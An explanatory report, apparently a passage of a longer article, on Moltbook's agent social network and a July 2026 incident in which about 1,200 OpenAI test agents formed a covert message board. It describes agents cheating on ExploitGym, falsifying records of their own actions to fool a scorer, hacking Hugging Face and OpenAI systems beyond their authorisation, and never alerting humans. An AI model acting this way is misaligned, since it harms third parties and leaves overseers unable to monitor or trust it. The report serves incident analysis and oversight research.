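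*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how such an agent reached Moltbook. The agent installed a file of instructions from the site, and its owner confirmed the registration by email and with a post on X. The instructions added Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it every 30 minutes by default. At each check, the agent downloaded a list of steps from Moltbook and followed it. It read recent posts, perhaps commented or wrote a post of its own, and stopped. By contrast, nobody had told OpenAI's agents to use the message board they built for themselves in July 2026.

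Owners could influence the posts without writing any. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners' configuration files set an agent's beliefs, tone, topics and posting rules. Owners could also tell an agent to post about something at any time. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 owners whose agents' posts stood out from those of other agents. Nearly all had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds did so at least weekly.

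Some of the owners' influence may have been unintentional. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared posts by 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X. The agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users in topics, values, emotion and style. This was also true of agents without a public description, which suggests that the resemblance came from everyday work for their owners. But the configuration files are private, so some of these owners may have written detailed instructions that the researchers could not see.

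The site could steer all the agents at once by changing its instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six such changes in the first 40 days. New posting limits changed behaviour immediately, but advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it was added to the list of steps. A redesign of that list after 1 March halved the number of daily posts. The agents had all downloaded the same new file, though someone who saw only the posts might have suspected a collective decision.

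### How many agents, and how much interaction

People could also post without using an agent. In February 2026, the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change the site's database. An intruder could have impersonated any agent, including the best-known ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

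The number of owners is weak support for that conclusion, because most registered agents never posted. On 2 February, Luo and colleagues found about 1.6 million registrations but only 20,894 agents that had posted. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents, links 2,328 agents to one X account but no more than four to any other. Most agents that posted therefore probably did not belong to a large group with the same owner, although their owners could still have told them what to write.

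Agents rarely had back-and-forth conversations. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussions they had started, and in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in 3.3% of cases, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which covers the site up to 31 July, also describes mostly one-way exchanges. This makes joint planning on the site less likely, but agents could still pick up ideas from posts they never answered.

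### Judging a post by its timing

An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person will prompt it at odd times. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this difference to separate autonomous posting from human-driven posting. He calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

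If an agent posts after gaps of 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours, the average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 1 hour, so the coefficient of variation is 0.25. With gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours and the coefficient is 1.3.

Li counted accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. His data covered 55,932 accounts over the site's first two weeks. The calculation required at least five posts, and 9,838 accounts had that many. Among these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

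These labels can misclassify autonomous agents, because an autonomous agent does not have to post at every check. If it posts with the same probability *p* at each check, its coefficient over a long record is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its checks would score about 0.71 and be labelled unclear, even if no person ever prompted it. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks to be labelled autonomous.

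Interruptions have a larger effect. Li says Moltbook was offline for 44 hours after the security breach. If an agent posted every four hours except for one 44-hour gap among 20 gaps, its coefficient would be 1.45, and Li would count it as human-influenced. The only gaps he mentions removing are those shorter than one second. When he looked at periods of a few days instead of the full two weeks, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% around the breach to 47.9% just after the restart.

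Li did not know for certain how any of the accounts were run, so he used the outage to check his method. The site had cancelled every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. He reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and takes this as evidence that people ran them. But any account that posted both before and after the outage has a long gap in its record, and that gap alone makes its timing look irregular.

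The study also contradicts itself about the outage. It says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times it gives are about 68 hours apart, and Lewis quotes posts made during that period. Li writes in one place that human-influenced agents returned first and in another that agents on a timer did. He finished the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

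Lewis accepts that very regular posting can prove automation but denies that irregular posting proves human involvement. An agent may wake off schedule because another agent mentioned it, or miss a scheduled check because its owner's laptop is off. Lewis looked for activity too fast for a person. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half within five seconds of the one before. Some comments of more than 500 characters were posted within milliseconds of each other.

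Such speed proves that software published the text, but a person may still have chosen the subject. In one post, eudaemon_0 asked other agents, "Do you have a private space to think?" The agent's regular job was to build a security tool for communication between agents, so the post fitted its owner's project, although out of context it could also pass for a plan to hide from humans.

Automated accounts can also appear to coordinate because one person runs them. Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments he collected in the site's early days, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to one person running a script, although the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. The timing is good evidence that the accounts were connected, but it can't show whether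 a person or the agents themselves coordinated them.

Later work has used the method more cautiously. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, describes regular timing only as "consistent" with automation.

### Where the famous themes came from

Li traced each of six themes to the first post or comment that contained certain keywords. He then checked the timing of the account that wrote it and compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart. He expected themes that depended on human effort to decline, because owners had to reconnect their agents.

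| Theme | Timing of the first account | Decline after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | unclear | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" (agents' talk about their owners) | not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | not classified | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that people probably started the first four themes. He attributes "my human" to the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. He reaches no conclusion about the origin of the secret languages.

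Li also stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he could classify only four of the six accounts that started themes, and only about 15% of all the accounts he classified counted as autonomous. Four picked at random from those he classified would include no autonomous account about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The declines are also hard to interpret, because "my human" came from the site's own instructions but fell further than three of the four themes that Li attributes to people.

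A human origin is especially doubtful for the theme of consciousness. Li traces the theme to a post of 28 January about error correction in several fields, and considers such sophisticated writing more typical of a person. But copies of Claude Opus 4 regularly turned to consciousness in Anthropic's tests without human involvement, so neither the topic nor the quality of the writing is evidence of a human author. The post also appears to be by an agent called Dominus. Lewis found that Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one that same night.

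There is better evidence against some of the posts that made the site famous. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Tracing screenshots is slower than computing a timing statistic, but it can settle individual cases.

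An agent can also write a post itself without sharing a new purpose with other agents. The computer scientist Simon Willison thought that the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data. Their instructions also encouraged this by suggesting that they start discussions about life as an agent. Crustafarianism, with its claws and moulting, drew on imagery already in the names OpenClaw and Moltbook. Agents that wrote about these subjects may have been responding to their prompt and setting.

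### Whether ideas and norms spread among agents

Agents can still influence each other after humans have shaped how they start. Lewis traced the spread of *isnad*, the Islamic practice of checking a saying by examining everyone who passed it on. An agent called AI-Noon, which assisted a Muslim household and had religious traditions built into its setup, introduced the idea on 29 January. Within hours, another agent, eudaemon_0, used other religious terms from AI-Noon's comments. It later helped popularise *isnad* as a way to check whether software and memory files could be trusted.

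The word appeared in 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts during the site's first twelve days. Of these, 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon, so most agents probably learned of the idea secondhand. This is good evidence that a concept supplied by an owner's configuration spread through the site. The count is a poor measure of how many agents adopted the idea, because one account can repeat a word many times and people may have prompted some of the posts.

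In Lai and colleagues' survey, 50 owners also answered a question about how much other agents' reactions had influenced their agent, and 34 of them said quite a bit or a great deal. However, the survey covered only owners of distinctive agents, and fewer than a fifth of those invited gave usable answers.

Researchers disagree about whether this amounted to shared norms. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents adopted the conventions of the communities where they posted and responded to upvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to one another, and no lasting leaders or shared points of reference emerged. Both could be partly right, because an agent can copy the style of the posts it is reading without changing how it behaves later. A norm in the stronger sense should persist after the agent stops seeing those posts.

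*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the same statistical patterns on Moltbook as in human communities. For example, a few posts attracted most of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time. These patterns are emergent, but they are not evidence of a common goal, because a feed that favours new or popular posts can produce similar patterns among users who share no goal.

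### What became of the site

Moltbook kept growing after Li wrote in February that it had largely wound down. Meta bought the site in March 2026, and by the end of July it held about 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments. Lai and colleagues found that each agent's posts became more repetitive over the weeks and that agents grew slightly more alike.

In February, Moltbook added a puzzle meant to admit AI agents and keep people out, but a person can have an AI solve it and then post whatever they like. According to *When Agents Talk*, people got around the site's verification to run spam campaigns.

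Moltbook does not record whether an owner drafted or edited a post. An agent's full transcript would often show whether the timer or a message from its owner prompted the post, but these transcripts are usually stored on owners' computers or rented servers, where neither the site nor outside researchers can read them.

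## The Hugging Face incident: how about 1,200 agents organised themselves

Unlike the researchers who studied Moltbook, investigators of the July 2026 incident had transcripts of most of the agents involved. METR could usually trace a message to the agent that wrote it, read the reasoning behind it and see how other agents responded. The agents had developed conventions for their message board and divided up the work, mostly to cheat on a test.

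### A test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes the test's 898 tasks, which are based on real flaws in popular software. Each task gives the agent a program, an input that triggers the flaw and a description of the problem. The agent must exploit the flaw to read a "flag", a piece of secret data, and submit the flag as proof.

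Many of the tasks have no solution. METR cites the creators' estimate that in about 30–40% of the programs, no attack through the given flaw can work. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, which is fewer than the roughly 270 to 360 that the creators' estimate implies. Models may have obtained some flags through a different flaw, or the estimate may be too high.

Agents turned to the message board mainly when they had tasks they could not solve. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

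OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so on average more than 20 worked on each task. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but they all had access to Artifactory, the internal store for software packages. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal research model, and nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

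### From notes to a message board

OpenAI traces the first message to a training run on 12 May. An agent needed a protein database file for its task but could not reach it. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking others to "upload if found!" OpenAI knows of no earlier note, so the agent probably did not know whether there were other agents to read it.

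The next day, other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. By late June, agents with unrelated tasks were using the store to help one another. Heavy traffic from agents crashed it on 4 July, and OpenAI switched to a fresh copy two days later. This erased all the messages before the incident managers had understood what they meant.

Erasing the messages did not change what the models had learned. OpenAI later found that some of its models, including the research model, had occasionally learned to use improvised channels when the official collaboration tool was switched off. It also found that further training had reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

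In a timeline of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison dates the start of the "highly persistent" model's training to 11 June, when agents were already using the earlier board. The July agents therefore probably did not have to invent the idea of a shared board. This is hard to establish without training the same model again without a shared store, and OpenAI reports no such experiment.

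On 8 July, agents started two boards in the fresh store. The first was in use by about 17:00 UTC but never became popular. The second began at about 23:00 with an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. The agent had concluded that the task was impossible and had noticed other agents using the same store. The others could see folders it created there, so it created one whose name was a request for help.

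Three hours after this message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953, so growth had already slowed. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually took part, a small minority of all the agents in the tests. Many of them belonged to batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

Agents often reacted to the board with excitement. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. Another called it "a covert mailbox among agents". Others reasoned more calmly that hundreds of agents might be running in parallel, some with the same task, and that they could ask these agents for help. One noted that the board was risky because the task did not tell agents to help each other.

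The excited passages may not be typical. In an online discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one of the investigators said that they had looked mostly at moments when agents made large advances and had not studied emotional language systematically.

### How to read a message

Folder names have a limited length, so the agents wrote in a clipped style, with underscores in place of spaces. PHASEONE10841's first message shows how much they could leave out:

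`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| zz | Puts the message near the top of the list, because the agents' usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order |
| HELP | The type of message, here a request for help |
| PHASEONE | The program in the agent's task, a test program for a decompressor called PhaseOne |
| ARV010841 | The flaw the agent had to use |
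| NO_CONSUMER | No other part of the program uses, or "consumes", the output of the faulty code, so the flaw cannot reveal the flag |
| SEEK_IDEA | The agent is looking for ideas |

The message contains only English words, names and numbers, but someone who did not know the task could hardly guess what "no consumer" meant. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. METR suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The agents could leave out what a copy of themselves would already know, which made their messages harder for people to read even though the agents weren't trying to hide the meaning.

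Later messages often named a sender and a recipient and ended with a label for the other agent to use in its reply. Many also contained "OS" followed by four digits, apparently the time of day. For example, an agent that created a mailbox at 21:13 UTC announced it in a message containing "OS2113". Most agents took names from their tasks or from numbers connected with them, and each name usually belonged to one agent throughout.

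METR sorted the messages of 7 to 13 July by type, mainly from their opening words:

| Type of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and holds | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

These categories are rough, since a greeting counted as information and an offer of help counted as a result. Still, agents seem to have used the board mainly to ask and answer questions. Only about 5% of the messages in the table were explicit attempts to organise the work.

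The board also carried more than 5,000 files. Each file was too long to fit in a folder name, so agents split it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and wrote programs to reassemble them. The pieces took up nearly a million entries, which made the list of messages slow to read.

Agents created mailboxes in response to this clutter. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, set up an inbox and told others how to write to it. Another agent saw a similar inbox the next day and created its own within minutes, reasoning that a separate folder would be quicker to read than the full list. Its inbox eventually held 124 entries.

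The first two agents probably had the idea independently, since copies of one model often think of the same thing. The later agent mentioned in its reasoning an inbox it had just seen, so it was responding to what another agent had done. These two cases would be hard to tell apart without the transcripts, because the three mailboxes look much the same.

### A shared plan based on a mistake

The agents found a way around their impossible tasks. Less than four hours after the board started, they could calculate the correct flag for any task, according to METR's summary of the investigation. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

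But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a stricter scorer that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. This was a reasonable inference, since ExploitGym's public code includes such a check, according to a commenter in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Agents that had already seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would find it in their transcripts. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running, partly by tampering with the test and with records of their own actions.

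A single agent had almost no way to discover the mistake, because it stopped running once it submitted its answer and never learned its score. More agents added few independent opinions, since most ran the same model and drew on the same paper. The group solved technical problems that one agent probably could not have, but most of this work was unnecessary because its members kept a false belief.

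### A coordinator without full control

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. It also called itself PHASEONE, plus a suffix that OpenAI redacted and METR replaced with "big". PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and sent it a file of notes, so the project could continue after the agent that began it ran out of budget.

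PHASEONE-big decided to delegate. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts", it wrote in its reasoning. It sent hundreds of assignments to named agents, who often passed parts of the work on to others. METR examined 30 agents chosen at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE-big. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

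While it was active, PHASEONE-big sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. METR estimates that its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators became more active. It was an important organiser, but other agents sent most of the assignments, so stopping it would probably have slowed some projects without ending the group's work.

Agents could also choose their own work. Some joined whichever project seemed most urgent, and copies with the same task formed teams to solve it or cheat on it. In rare cases, agents made explicit trades, such as offering to watch over another agent's work if it did the same for them, but they usually shared their findings without asking for anything in return.

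### Holds, vetoes and signatures

With so many agents using the same files and accounts, one could easily ruin another's work. The agents developed a small set of terms to prevent this. An "owner" was the agent responsible for something. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to tell them to end an activity, and VETO to block a proposal. Nobody could enforce these rules, so they worked only when agents chose to follow them.

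In one case, they worked well. A team had agreed that only one agent, B, should change a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done in a similar emergency, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D and agreed to hold off on making changes.

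A veto also stopped an agent from emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. The agent had asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO", and it complied when another agent, 38148c, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access to something). Yet 38148c itself played a leading part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Other attempts at coordination failed:

- One agent noted that many others were violating a hold, although it chose to keep to it.
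- Another found that somebody had overwritten its files despite its hold. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent and rushed to undo the change before a scheduled job could run.
- A third proposed a risky step and promised to wait for vetoes, but allowed only about 40 seconds. No other agent was likely to read the message and reply in that time, and the agent took the silence as permission.

False information also spread. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset without warning, which erased recent work. After two large waves of resets, one agent assumed the next would come after a similar interval. It warned others and persuaded some to hurry their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time. In other projects, agents accidentally set off their own automatic alerts and apologised to the board for the confusion.

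On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action it had not intended. Anyone could write any name in a message, so the agents began to use digital signatures. An agent signs its messages with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check that the signature is genuine.

This could prove that two messages came from the same source, but not that the source had been honest about its name. At least 19 agents published keys within about two and a half hours, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. In at least one case, an agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. The convention outlasted the group that introduced it, as a later set of agents found the board after 13 July and started signing their messages too.

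### What agents gave up for the group

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task. On 9 July, agents wanted to know whether they could cause a reset deliberately. One of them urged agent 53927, which had little budget left, to try a method that might permanently crash 53927. Agent 53927 agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others were warning everybody not to repeat the test. METR found that 53927's transcript ended soon after the test.

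Learning about the scorer required a similar sacrifice, because the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer. The agent could arrange for information to reach the board at that point, but it would no longer be running and could not benefit. One agent wrote, "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add". On 11 July, several agents helped another prepare such an experiment. After that agent submitted its answer, the board received part of the command that ran the scorer.

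PHASEONE-big appointed recruiters to find volunteers, who could then come under pressure. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to take part in a dangerous experiment but tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result could help hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against wasting its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It decided to keep its promise, though METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes this pressure as "very human" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, her personal account of the investigation.

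Not all the volunteers were close to the end of their budgets. One still had a very large budget and at first worried that the experiment "forfeits our chance". It agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it was poisoned. This was wrong, because the scorer did not read transcripts and the agent could probably have passed by submitting the flag it had already seen.

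The agents did not always put the group first. Agent 49903, which had proposed the experiments on the scorer, prepared one itself but cancelled it minutes before submitting it. It estimated that the attempt would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%. Many agents also still preferred work that helped with their own tasks. However, METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the board while leaving the work to others.

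Training is a simpler explanation for the agents' language of sacrifice than feelings of loyalty. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate, and agents may have treated requests on the board much like instructions from a legitimate partner. One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training could explain the collaboration, but METR was not allowed to investigate how the behaviour had arisen.

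### The turn to Hugging Face

The attack also grew out of a request for help. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain other agents' attempts at similar tasks, and asked on the board whether anyone had access. Other agents took up the search. Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data by exploiting software flaws and using credentials that people had accidentally exposed online.

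Most agents joined only after others had shown that an attack could work. At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, agent 38148c obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent repeated the result and posted it, and a third left its previous project, alerted the other agents on the board and set up a place to organise the work. Participation rose steeply from about 06:00. Around noon, hundreds of agents switched to the attack, and by 16:00 it accounted for most of the traffic on the board.

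Other agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, took over the coordination of this effort instead of PHASEONE-big and assigned agents to separate parts of the attack, which they called "lanes". The group could change direction within hours because a promising result was enough to attract agents from other projects, whoever was coordinating them.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them (58%) took part in the attack. Some of the others had stopped running before it began, so the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack give a better measure of how many joined when they had the chance. More than 90% of these joined, or at least 480. The remaining 170 to 220 attackers must have come to the board later. Some agents may have taken part only briefly.

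At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. METR does not know why, but an outside process probably ended the runs, since the agents had not discussed a common deadline and their budgets were unlikely to run out together. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and one reported this to the board.

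### Why agents joined, and why none called for help

METR had AI agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants, around 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. Many gave more than one:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
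| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program in the agent's task | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

METR did not check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined for reasons other than being told to by another agent, and helping the group was the least common reason. This is consistent with the sacrifices of the previous days, because information about the scorer would have helped every agent, including the one that found it. The first two reasons overlap too much for the table to settle the disagreement between METR and OpenAI over the main motive.

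Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. JAN183411, for example, hoped to find the private logs of earlier agents given the same task. It reasoned that even failed attempts might contain "novel exploration", and that it had enough budget to "help broader ecosystem".

Most of the agents seem to have known that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). METR found many such statements and no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. It based this on only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the exact proportion of agents that knew is unknown.

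The agents rarely changed what they did after recognising the problem. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". It treated the number of other participants as a justification, although nearly all of them were copies of the same model and had no more authority than it did. On a board like this, each agent that joined the attack could make the next one more likely to join.

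A few agents held back. One concluded that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and decided not to join the attack. Another found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to because of the ethical risk, but it kept using credentials it had no right to use. Fewer than 10% of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and METR does not say how many of these did so for ethical reasons.

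No agent is known to have alerted a human. METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another, running in an automated test, asked itself, "We can notify? No user". These agents did not look for another way to reach a person. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. One that had found a private key in some logs called there for urgent containment.

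## The Hugging Face incident: what the operator noticed and what investigators reconstructed

OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board in late May and again in late June, and the agents carried on both times. In July, the company did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public announcement and found out four days later that its own agents were responsible.

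### The signals and what OpenAI did about them

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | Signal or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
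| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic crashed the package store, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new copy with fixes |
| 7 July | Hacking tests restarted | Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
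| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared evidence |

The responders on 27 June knew that agents were leaving one another messages and using the package store to reach other systems, but they did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the store a day earlier. They might have discovered this if they had stopped the run, but OpenAI found out only eight days later, after the crash.

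In early July, OpenAI treated the problem as a software flaw. It removed a login that many agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to the store's developer. These repairs were sensible but did nothing about models that had learned to look for such flaws. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was.

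By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the alert that day was unrelated to Hugging Face. Between the alert and the first shutdowns, the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

The connection became clear when the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because its investigators knew that an intruder had taken them. Those investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI before OpenAI did.

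### Failures of detection and failures of escalation

Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, count three occasions on which OpenAI detected a problem and then dismissed it or failed to escalate it. They say it is a common misunderstanding that the company failed to detect the agents' collusion and hacking. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, instead blames inadequate monitoring, which failed to alert the researchers running the test.

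Both explanations are right, but for different periods. In May, June and early July, people saw the board or the damage but failed to interpret and escalate what they saw. Detection failed between 8 and 13 July, when agents built a new board and broke into another company. OpenAI reports no alert about either. On 17 July, OpenAI knew about the break-in and had the agents' messages on its own servers, but nobody had a reason to connect the two.

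Better monitoring would help only with the second kind of failure, because an alert makes no difference if the person who receives it decides not to act. Staff may have let the agents continue on 27 June because scanning a network looks normal during a hacking test. OpenAI does not explain the decision, though it acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and is reviewing its procedures separately. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation, so no outsider has published an explanation either.

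### How the investigators pieced the events together

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly with two kinds of record. One was the copy OpenAI made of the message board on 20 July. The part of the store that agents had used contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with the letters that marked a message. About 87% of these were fragments of files. The investigators sorted the fragments into 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, which left about 63,000 ordinary messages.

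The other record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators used them to find out who wrote a message, what its author was trying to do and how its readers reacted.

Tracing messages to their authors also showed the investigators how much they were missing. OpenAI had at first given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only 3 of those to their authors. OpenAI later traced 6, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack.

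OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely or certain author for 6 more. METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced well over 95% of activity on the board. That is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since with one message in 100 unaccounted for, the true share missing could still be about 5%. Few investigations of this kind include such a check, however.

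The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from the moments when an agent saw the current time. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, they would date step 240 to 10:20. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes of the actual time. The largest error was about nine hours. Errors are most likely near the start or end of a transcript, where fewer known times were available.

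Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol go through them twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or considering whether to alert a human. The model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up what they found. The investigators also read selected passages themselves and talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

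All this used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. METR accepted no payment for the work.

### What the reconstruction could have missed

**Missing records.** Some transcripts end too early, and resets of the agents' computing environments erased parts of others. The copy of the board also leaves out messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, including on an outside service and in datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package store. METR considers it unlikely that agents altered the board, but could not rule it out, because they had regained administrator access before OpenAI copied it.

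In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents successfully faked part of the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. Extensive or subtle falsification would be harder to find, but METR would have expected to see some intermediate cases if it had occurred.

OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and assumed that a scorer would have used similar transcripts. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI did not count the cases METR found. Neither organisation explains the difference, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The difference matters because a monitor that reads falsified actions could miss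 an attack even if it reads every line.

The fakes also show how easily a search can miss something nobody has thought to look for. The investigators' earlier search for deception missed them, and the investigators discovered the successful fakes only on their third visit. They then searched specifically for tampering, but still missed the fake made by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the main board.

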